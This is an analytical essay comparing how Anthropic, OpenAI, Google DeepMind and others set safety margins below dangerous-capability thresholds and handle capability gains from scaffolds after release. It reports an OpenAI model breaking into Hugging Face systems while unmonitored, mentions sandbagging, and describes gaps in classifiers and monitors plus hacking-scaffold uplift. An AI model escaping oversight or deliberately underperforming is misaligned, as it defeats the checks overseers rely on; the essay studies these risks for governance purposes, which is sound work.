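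Testers also had to informally forecast how much widely available techniques would improve before the next full assessment, and how the same model would score then. Anthropic hoped to make these forecasts good enough to rely on when judging risk, which implies that they weren't yet.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the changes. Testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine exactly how large a buffer should be. The first reason is convincing, given the shortfalls Anthropic had just disclosed. A careful test every six months is probably more useful than two rushed ones that leave out step-by-step reasoning. The second is also true, but a company can choose a cautious buffer without knowing exactly the right size.

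In an appendix to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic roughly estimated how fast leading models had advanced between 2018 and 2024. It attributed a factor of 4.2 a year to more training computation, 2.8 to better algorithms and, informally, 3 to post-training enhancements, which multiply to about 35. If post-training enhancements improved a fixed model threefold a year, they would add a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. The original policy's 1.5-fold buffer for a model in training would then have covered a three-month interval but not a six-month one. The sixfold buffer for a released model would have lasted about 20 months.

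The calculation is crude, since some of those enhancements may work only when a developer builds them into a new model, and gains come in bursts. Anthropic also could not have used it to work out how to set a pass mark in biology. But it could have supported a provisional buffer with wide error bars, and outsiders could then have argued about whether the buffer was large enough.

The new wording is much harder to check because Anthropic didn't define "surprising". For example, the StarHarness scaffold nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark within months of the model's release, and people might disagree about whether that was a surprising advance or the sort that happens every year. A developer could satisfy the test after almost any large gain by saying that nobody had expected it.

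In another respect, version 2.0 was stricter. Under version 1.0, if a model set off the alarm, Anthropic would pause and investigate, and might conclude that the test had been too cautious. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertainty about future techniques could therefore lead to stronger safeguards even when no test showed that the model was dangerous.

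### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule this out. Anthropic had allowed for precautionary designations in the policy. It expected a period, possibly a long one, in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor dismiss the risk.

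The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, make or use such weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards included automatic filters on dangerous conversations and stronger protection against theft of the weights by criminals or terrorists. Once these were in place, it mattered much less whether Opus 4 was just below or just above the threshold, because the safeguards for that level would already be running if a customer later found a scaffold that took the model across it.

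Applying safeguards early can therefore replace a margin at a particular threshold, but Anthropic still had to assess how far the model was from the next one. That threshold was the ability to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources and expert staff. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4 safeguards, including protection of the weights against theft by states, but had not yet fully specified them. Early application is practical when safeguards are nearly ready but much harder when nobody has built them, in which case a developer would again need to know how far away the threshold was.

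Under this approach, outsiders also learn little about how close the developer thinks a model is to a threshold, because a model ten times below it can receive the same precaution as one barely below it. A model with dangerous capabilities is safe to offer only while the safeguards work. A margin would still protect the public if a filter failed, because the model behind it couldn't give much dangerous help.

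### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

By early 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February while version 2.2 was still in force, describes how the company reached its decision. Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without refusals, and used the highest score any of them achieved, which is a sensible way to avoid one kind of under-elicitation.

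Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, so the tests could no longer show that it was safely below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of employees, and concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

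The survey later became the main evidence for ruling out dangerous automation of research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, a new kind of public assessment. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The weights would stay the same, so Anthropic was asking its staff to forecast gains after release. Anthropic, which had tried in 2023 to cover such gains with a factor of six, was now relying partly on its employees' forecasts.

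The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same option as someone who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, Anthropic couldn't have concluded that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%, although Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. After objecting to that description, METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

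METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. Following up only on the worrying answers also creates a bias, because it can correct people who overestimated the model but not those who underestimated it.

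The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's experience of running trials with programmers also made it doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the most that better elicitation could achieve, particularly guesses from employees who hadn't spent long with the model.

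The argument had another gap, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher. For example, it could run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose what to study. Even if Anthropic showed that AI could not fully automate research, the danger it was trying to assess could therefore remain.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. Some of the reassuring evidence, including the months of public use, couldn't have existed when Anthropic decided to release the model.

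Anthropic had limited the consequences of misjudging whether a model had crossed this threshold. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed it needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 safeguards. When it released the previous model, Anthropic had also promised to write reports to the required standard for more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, because it didn't want to depend on such subjective judgements. It published its Opus 4.6 report within days of the launch, again relying on a precaution instead of a margin.

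METR suggested simple changes that would make the forecast more informative, including a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. METR's review also had a limitation, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR hopes to remove the general veto from future reviews.

### Risk Reports after February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The latest version it lists is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. In that version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), there is no buffer, no headroom and no requirement to forecast better elicitation. The main commitments in each generation of the policy compare as follows:

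| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated margin | Factor of six in effective compute | Headroom of no stated size | None |
| Next assessment | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated techniques | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for certain new models |
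| Later techniques | Covered by the buffer and repeated tests | No crossing without "surprising advances", plus informal forecasts | No specific requirement |
| If a released model needs stronger safeguards | Stop supplying new customers, check existing uses and add safeguards in an emergency | Add temporary safeguards, or withdraw the model if they aren't enough | No fixed procedure, but the next Risk Report must assess the model's risks |

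Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of competition. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It therefore separated the steps it would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry. It now commits to delaying highly capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it may still pause at other times.

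This argument does little to justify removing the margin, though it may justify a weaker promise to pause. A company can measure how far its model is below a threshold and publish the result, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's other reason applies more directly to the margin. It said that AI was developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Without a fixed test, there is no fixed point from which to measure a margin, so the problem Anthropic had described in 2024 had become more serious.

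The Risk Reports give some protection against capability gains in older models, because each report must cover every model, however old, that Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen date. That date can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic must set out the evidence about each model's capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, although it can discuss similar models together. This duty is clearer than the "as needed" checks in version 2.2, and the public can see the result.

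Outside its regular reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It doesn't have to publish one when somebody finds a new technique for an old model. For example, one day after the date that a report covers, somebody could publish a scaffold that makes an existing Claude model much better at planning laboratory work. That report may not come out for another 30 days, and the next could follow six months later, so Anthropic could go about seven months without publishing an assessment of the change. The next report would have to present Anthropic's evidence about the model, but Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have to repeat the tests with the new scaffold.

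How much this matters depends on the threshold. For the one covering help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as those of ASL-3. This makes the precaution it took for Opus 4 a standing rule, so a model whose later gains take it across that threshold shouldn't be left with safeguards meant for a lower level.

A margin would be more useful for automated research, where the threshold is now much higher. Version 2.2 set the threshold at automating the work of one entry-level researcher. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has a separate category for the risk that less capable systems might sabotage its work,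 and it acknowledges that earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automation might be sensible. Such thresholds would provide much of the benefit of a margin by giving warning before a model reached the dangerous level.

The cost limit also means that a scaffold could push a model over the threshold without making it more accurate. If a model could do all the research but cost 20 times as much as the staff, a scaffold that cut its costs to a quarter would bring it within the limit. Gundlach and colleagues found much larger savings in extreme cases.

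Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering risks as of 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Reaching the top of these tests also makes later gains harder to detect, since a test that every new model passes can't show how much a better scaffold adds.

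The same commentary describes a problem with the safeguards that had replaced the margin in biology and chemistry. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests and answers. It retrospectively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". During such a gap, a model that has crossed the threshold has less protection than its developer believes, and no margin remains to compensate.

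Anthropic is also still looking for ways to measure how close its models are to replacing its researchers. On one such test, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi (2026). These scores are for different models, so they don't show how much a single model gains after release while its weights stay the same. Anthropic could measure that by repeating the test on Mythos Preview each time a better scaffold appeared, which would give it some of the evidence it lacked when it abandoned the sixfold buffer.

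## What margins do other developers promise?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also put numbers in their first safety frameworks and later removed them. Their numbers set how often the companies would test, whereas Anthropic's factor of six set how far below the danger level a test should give a warning. Frequent testing helps while a model is still improving in training, but it helps after release only if the developer keeps testing. Neither company clearly promises to retest a released model when an outsider finds a better technique.

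### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after Anthropic's first policy. It rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

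OpenAI promised to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The doubling rule was stricter than Anthropic's, which allowed a fourfold increase between tests, but OpenAI didn't state a buffer to go with it.

A short interval without a buffer can give less protection than a longer one with a buffer. Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and that the tests detect the danger only once the model reaches that level. A model at 590 units passes, and it could reach 1,180 before OpenAI's doubling rule requires another test. Under Anthropic's original design, a model that barely passed would be tested again at about 400, well before it became dangerous. OpenAI might have tested sooner, since doubling was only one of its triggers.

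OpenAI also relied on forecasts. If it expected a model to reach high risk without safeguards, it had to strengthen its security against theft by the time the model got there. If it expected critical risk, it needed enough safeguards by then to bring the risk back down to high. OpenAI explained that these measures take time to put in place. Such a forecast is a margin measured in months instead of computation or test scores, although OpenAI didn't specify how many months it needed.

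One of its example scenarios has OpenAI's safety team discover a much more effective way of prompting and recalculate how quickly the risk is growing. The team now projects critical hacking ability within six months, when a new model finishes training. The chief executive accepts the forecast, and OpenAI stops training that model until it has safeguards that will keep the risk at high or below.

This response makes sense for the model in training, but the same prompt would also work immediately on models that customers were already using, and the scenario includes no step for those models. OpenAI's general promise to test before, during and after training might have covered them.

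Whenever it tested a model, OpenAI promised to look for the "worst known case". Testers would write prompts tailored to the particular kind of misuse and fine-tune versions of the model for it, without any safeguards. This was a strong commitment against under-elicitation, but the word "known" limited it to existing techniques. Any technique invented later would not be covered until the next test.

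### A lower bound without an upper one

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. The framework now tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's instructions for measuring capabilities no longer include the doubling rule. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often because advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training. A rule based on the amount of training would miss some of those gains, which may be one reason OpenAI dropped it.

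OpenAI instead runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It chooses scores in advance, called indicative thresholds, as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. If the results need closer study, it can bring in experts or commission laboratory work. An indicative threshold could contain a margin. For example, if models usually pass a set of textbook hacking exercises long before they can break into a well-defended company, a pass mark on the exercises gives early warning. But nobody can work out how early the warning comes without knowing how much harder the real attack is.

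OpenAI's instructions for elicitation are more specific. Testers should try to get as much from the model as an attacker could, using its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning the model.

OpenAI accepts that even this won't find everything. Because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving, it treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and says it takes the uncertainty into account. That is accurate, but a decision to release a model requires an upper bound. Suppose a model scores 28% on a set of hacking tasks and would be dangerous at 50%. Testers know it can score at least 28%, but not whether it might score 35% or 60% next year. Somebody has to estimate the highest score it could plausibly reach, and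 OpenAI doesn't explain how its staff should do that.

OpenAI comes closer to such a margin when it addresses sandbagging, the possibility that a model might deliberately do badly in tests. One response it suggests is to use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would score if it tried. OpenAI could apply the same idea to future scaffolds by estimating how well the model might do with better tools, then choosing safeguards for that score.

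The framework is weakest on models already in use. OpenAI promises to follow developments in elicitation and "reassess our evaluations as needed", but it could improve its tests without rerunning them on old models. The rules apply to new or updated deployments that might reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards. These include new models and agents, as well as significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features.

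All of those are decisions by OpenAI. If it released a model in March and added a memory feature in June that made the model much better at long hacking tasks, the June change could require a new assessment. If a university group instead published a memory scaffold with the same effect, the rule wouldn't clearly apply, because OpenAI wouldn't have deployed anything, even though anyone who downloaded the scaffold would get the same increase in capability.

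### A decision every six months

OpenAI has a companion document for meeting legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it contains something closer to a schedule. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides every six months whether to update its risk reports for its most capable models. It can skip an update in three circumstances:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
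- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

OpenAI must make this decision, but it doesn't have to run new tests first. That makes the first exception hard to apply, because a company would have to try some better scaffolds to be confident that they haven't changed a model's capabilities. It is also unclear whether a scaffold changes "the model's capabilities", since the weights remain the same. A company could reasonably argue that it doesn't, which would excuse it from updating the report after a large gain.

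OpenAI says it may run lighter tests if it has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. A scaffold built outside the company that doubled a model's hacking score would seem to be a good reason. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI must also reassess the risk and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training, changes in how its own systems use the model, and a serious incident. They don't include a technique invented elsewhere, though one could qualify.

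More usefully, OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risk might fail. It could write, for instance, that the case fails if any public scaffold gets the model above 45% on a named test. Other people could then check whether that had happened. The framework doesn't require such a figure, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the conditions.

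### How an alert threshold works as a margin

Google DeepMind said in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, that it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It said it would design the tests to leave "an adequate safety buffer" below each Critical Capability Level, its term for a dangerous level of capability.

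If a model can grow sixfold between tests, the buffer must be at least sixfold. If danger starts at 600 units, for example, the tests must give a warning at 100 or below, because a model that has just passed might not be tested again until it reaches 600. A forum post, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, therefore describes the plan as a buffer of at least sixfold.

Anthropic's buffer was also sixfold, but it tested after every fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 to spare at the next test. A buffer of exactly six would have left Google DeepMind nothing to spare for a model in training, unless the three-month rule brought the test forward. The post also objected that the testing intervals were only an aim.

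Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, omits those intervals. The company now sets alert thresholds that it describes as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. These thresholds can combine test scores with expert opinion and other evidence, and are meant to catch a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

Suppose a released model becomes dangerous when it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its score rises by two points a month as people find better ways to use it. If the next assessment is six months away, the model could gain 12 points before then. With another 3 points for test error, the alert threshold should be 15 points below the dangerous level, at 35%. If the model scores 38%, its developer needs to act now because it could reach 50% before anyone tests it again.

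If progress speeds up to three points a month, the developer needs room for 18 points of gains and 3 of error, so the alert threshold should fall to 29%. Or the developer can leave the threshold at 35% and test every four months, since four months of gains at the new rate again come to 12 points. Google DeepMind says it may make either adjustment if the rate of progress makes its safety buffer too small.

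When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually involving stronger safeguards. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. That could be the right decision, because a model might do well on textbook exercises and still fail against a real company's defences, which would mean the threshold had been set too low. But the same rule would also let a developer shrink its margin just when a model had used it up. The framework doesn't give the distances between alert thresholds and critical levels, so outsiders can't tell from it which has happened.

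The calculation also depends on the model being assessed again. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before it first releases a new model. It does another for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google DeepMind thinks the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the risk. It usually checks for such improvements after a round of further training.

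A model that nobody trains further could therefore go without another scheduled assessment for as long as people use it, and no margin can cover an unlimited wait. In the example with gains of two points a month, two years would add 48 points. With 3 more for test error, the margin would be 51 points, and the alert threshold would have to be below zero.

Google DeepMind can still respond sooner. It says it manages risks before and after release, learns from monitoring and may run its early-warning tests more often. When it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it can also consider "capability improvements after the risk assessment". But that assessment is for models that have already reached one of its thresholds, so a model just below an alert threshold, where future improvements matter most to the margin, wouldn't get one.

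### Allowing for other people's effort

Google DeepMind is more explicit than OpenAI about testing what other people will build. It tries to use suitable scaffolds and inference computation to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". For example, testers can build a scaffold based on their best guess at what a hacking group might have in six months, which should reveal more capabilities than using the best scaffold already available.

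It also acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because, as a leading AI company, it doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder at using AI to speed up that research. It may therefore also use its own progress to judge the danger.

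This is a good argument about effort, since Google's researchers have every reason to get the most out of their models. It is less reassuring about new techniques, because a small team can think of something a large company missed, and the original step-by-step prompt took almost no resources to use once somebody had thought of it.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less severe harm. A model should normally reach the tracked level for weapons before the critical one, so safeguards can start earlier. For models that might escape human control, the tracked level begins where Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine that control, so the company can act without first proving the danger. More generally, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies some safeguards before models reach its critical levels, as part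 of normal development.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Seven included an intention to elicit models' full capabilities, and nine covered when or how often the company would test. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, METR found the following:

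| Developer | Wording of its thresholds | Intends to elicit full capability? | Covers the timing of tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | "qualitative capability thresholds" | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" | No | No |

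A company can cover timing by promising to test before release, so a "yes" in the last column doesn't mean it will retest an old model when techniques improve.

Meta's definition makes a threshold depend partly on what other tools can do. A new scaffold might make Meta's model and every rival model much more useful to an attacker. The danger would rise, but Meta's model might not be unique in enabling it.

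Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and defines these levels with descriptions rather than scores because descriptions are more flexible while the science is still developing. For weapons, "medium" means the model gives an expert some help with a known threat, while "high" can mean it gives meaningful help to somebody with an ordinary science education. Experts may be able to tell these levels apart, but they would struggle to say how close a medium-risk model is to high risk.

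Amazon applies safeguards when tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, which means the danger must be proven first. If a threshold is 50% and the best estimate for a model is 45%, give or take 10 points, the tests haven't demonstrated a crossing, but they haven't ruled one out.

xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores, which should make it easier to state a margin and check it. But METR found no intention in xAI's policy to test for full capability, so a model could stay below a numerical limit only because its scaffold was weak.

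### Four questions for the largest developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made these commitments about margins and later techniques:

| Framework | Margin in numbers? | Interval for retesting? | Allows for future techniques? | Must retest a released model when techniques improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No | No, but a Risk Report every three to six months | No specific requirement | No, though the next Risk Report must cover the model |
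| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | No figure in its testing rules | No, it reassesses its tests "as needed" | Yes, it treats results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" | No, the rules cover a "new or updated deployment" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No, only "appropriate safety margins" | No, but a decision "once every six months" on updating reports | Yes, it expects "progress in model scaffolding and elicitation techniques" | Not automatically, but it "may" run lighter tests |
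| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No, but alert thresholds are "marginally earlier" than critical levels | No, new models and improved versions trigger assessments | Partly, it tests for systems that "will likely be produced" | No, but it "may run early warning evaluations more frequently" |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both recognise that people will get more from their models after release, but recognising this doesn't in itself oblige them to act. Under Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's six-monthly decisions, someone at least has to look at older models on a regular schedule. A rule that depends on noticing an important new technique could work faster, but it could also fail completely if the person responsible misses the technique or doesn't think it's important.

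### When OpenAI can't rule out a threshold

As an example of what it calls an appropriate safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In July 2025 it gave ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software, a precautionary High rating for biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, the same rating for hacking.

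A precautionary designation does contain a margin for test error. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% and OpenAI's estimates could be wrong by 10 points. OpenAI can't rule out that a model scoring 40% or more has reached the threshold, so it applies the safeguards from 40% upward.

Whether this also covers later techniques depends on what OpenAI has to rule out. The Frontier Governance Framework refers to cases where a threshold "had been reached", which describes the model's current abilities. A model that scores 35% could really be at 45% after allowing for test error, still below the threshold. If new scaffolds then add 10 points over six months, it could be at 55%, past the threshold, without the safeguards. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dealt with this by requiring the company to show that ordinary advances wouldn't take a model across the threshold. OpenAI may make a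 similar allowance when it treats its results as a lower bound, but it doesn't say how large the allowance is.

A developer relying on a margin argues that the model is too weak to give an attacker serious help, even with tools that will probably appear soon. Once OpenAI has made a precautionary designation, it argues instead that attackers can't get that help even if the model is able to give it. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lists several ways to support that claim. The model may reliably refuse, monitors may catch misuse before it does too much harm, or OpenAI may let only trusted people use the model.

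The evidence has to change too. A hacking score helps establish whether a model is weak, but it doesn't measure how well a filter works. To measure that, testers need to attack the safeguards and see what gets through.

As with Claude Opus 4, the safeguards are already running if a later scaffold pushes the model over the threshold. But the same scaffold might make those safeguards less effective. It could divide an attack into many small programming jobs that look harmless on their own, making the model more useful to the attacker and the misuse harder for monitors to recognise. A developer should therefore retest its safeguards when techniques improve, even if it no longer needs to know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

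Precautionary safeguards offer much less protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the model's refusals and avoid monitoring. Unless the developer limits who gets the weights, it must again rely on the model being weak.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified, much as Anthropic had done for ASL-4. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In hacking, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. When OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

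OpenAI hadn't published that update by 7 August 2026, when it decided that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI's models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework, but gave neither the new text nor a publication date.

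By then, OpenAI's late start was already disrupting its work. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that many Astra and hacking-related research jobs couldn't resume until they met stricter security requirements. Some Astra training continued under the new requirements. This complied with the rule to halt development only if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI didn't say that they did.

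The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the highest risks, and had left out some other work involving tools.

OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it monitors. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers was a similar failure, because both companies based their case for safety on a safeguard that covered less than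 it should have.

Astra's case shows why a developer needs a margin below a threshold when the next set of safeguards will take months to build. Because Astra hadn't been released yet, the case doesn't show how well a precaution works after later inventions. Version 2 required OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, but it didn't set a score at which that work had to begin.

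## What have outsiders got from models after release?

Outsiders often publish much better scores than a model's developer did. The gap measures a gain from new techniques only if both teams tested the same model on the same tasks with similar budgets, and few of the best-known comparisons meet all three conditions. Of six prominent cases from 2024 to 2026, five are about hacking, and two come from companies that sell AI security products.

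### Two hacking benchmarks in 2024

In April 2024, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues) introduced a set of security tests built at Meta. In one group of tests, a model read a short, flawed program and had to find an input that would make the program misbehave. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in November 2023, scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta's team concluded that language models weren't yet likely to have a disruptive effect on either cyber attack or defence.

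Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) got GPT-4 Turbo to score 1.00 on the same group. They work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, and had been building an agent called Naptime since mid-2023. Meta's test allowed only the answer as a reply, while Naptime let the model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts, watch the program as it ran and check whether an attempt had worked.

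Glazunov and Brand also measured how much repeated attempts helped without these tools. With Meta's original prompt, 20 attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20. In Naptime it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten, so most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to reason.

The gain on a second, harder group of tests was smaller than it first looked. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 in Naptime with 20 attempts, but some of the programs had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 0.55. On the corrected tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 even without Naptime, thanks to 20 attempts and more reliable crash detection. Naptime therefore added about 0.23, compared with an apparent gain of 0.60.

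Some models did worse with more tools. On the corrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for a single attempt fell from 0.27 to 0.22 when run in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought a model needs a certain level of ability before it can string so many tool calls together. Clearer instructions also helped. On the first group of tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, with 20 attempts, after they added one sentence telling it to find a flaw and exploit it.

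Meta was testing another company's model, so the case shows how badly an outside tester can underestimate a model, but not whether OpenAI had also underestimated it. Glazunov and Brand also cautioned that models still had to improve substantially before they would make much difference to a professional's daily work.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, got a similar result with simpler tools. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level exercises in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The team excluded 15 exercises, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Its best agent, which ran mainly on GPT-4o, solved 81 of the remaining 85 (95%), with up to five attempts at each.

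Turtayev and colleagues contrasted this with the 29% that Google DeepMind had reported earlier that year, but that test used Gemini 1.0, so much of the 66-point difference could be due to the different model. Turtayev and colleagues' own baseline is a fairer comparison. In a scaffold close to the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 26 exercises with one attempt and 43 with ten. In the improved scaffold, it solved 79 with five attempts, or 81 when a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, wrote the plan. GPT-4o alone therefore gained 36 exercises, or about 42 points, even though the baseline had twice as many attempts.

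The improvements were ordinary. The model wrote down its reasoning before each action, made a plan partway through, and had common hacking tools and more time to run them. When any one of them was undone, the model solved two to eight fewer exercises, so no single one explains the result. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that explores several lines of reasoning at once, solved no additional exercises.

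The team worried that GPT-4o might have seen the answers during training. When the team told the agent to submit answers without doing the exercises, it got nine right, although seven of those were probably easy. Memorization is unlikely to account for a gain of 36, especially since the same model with the same training had produced the baseline, but the team couldn't rule out that it contributed.

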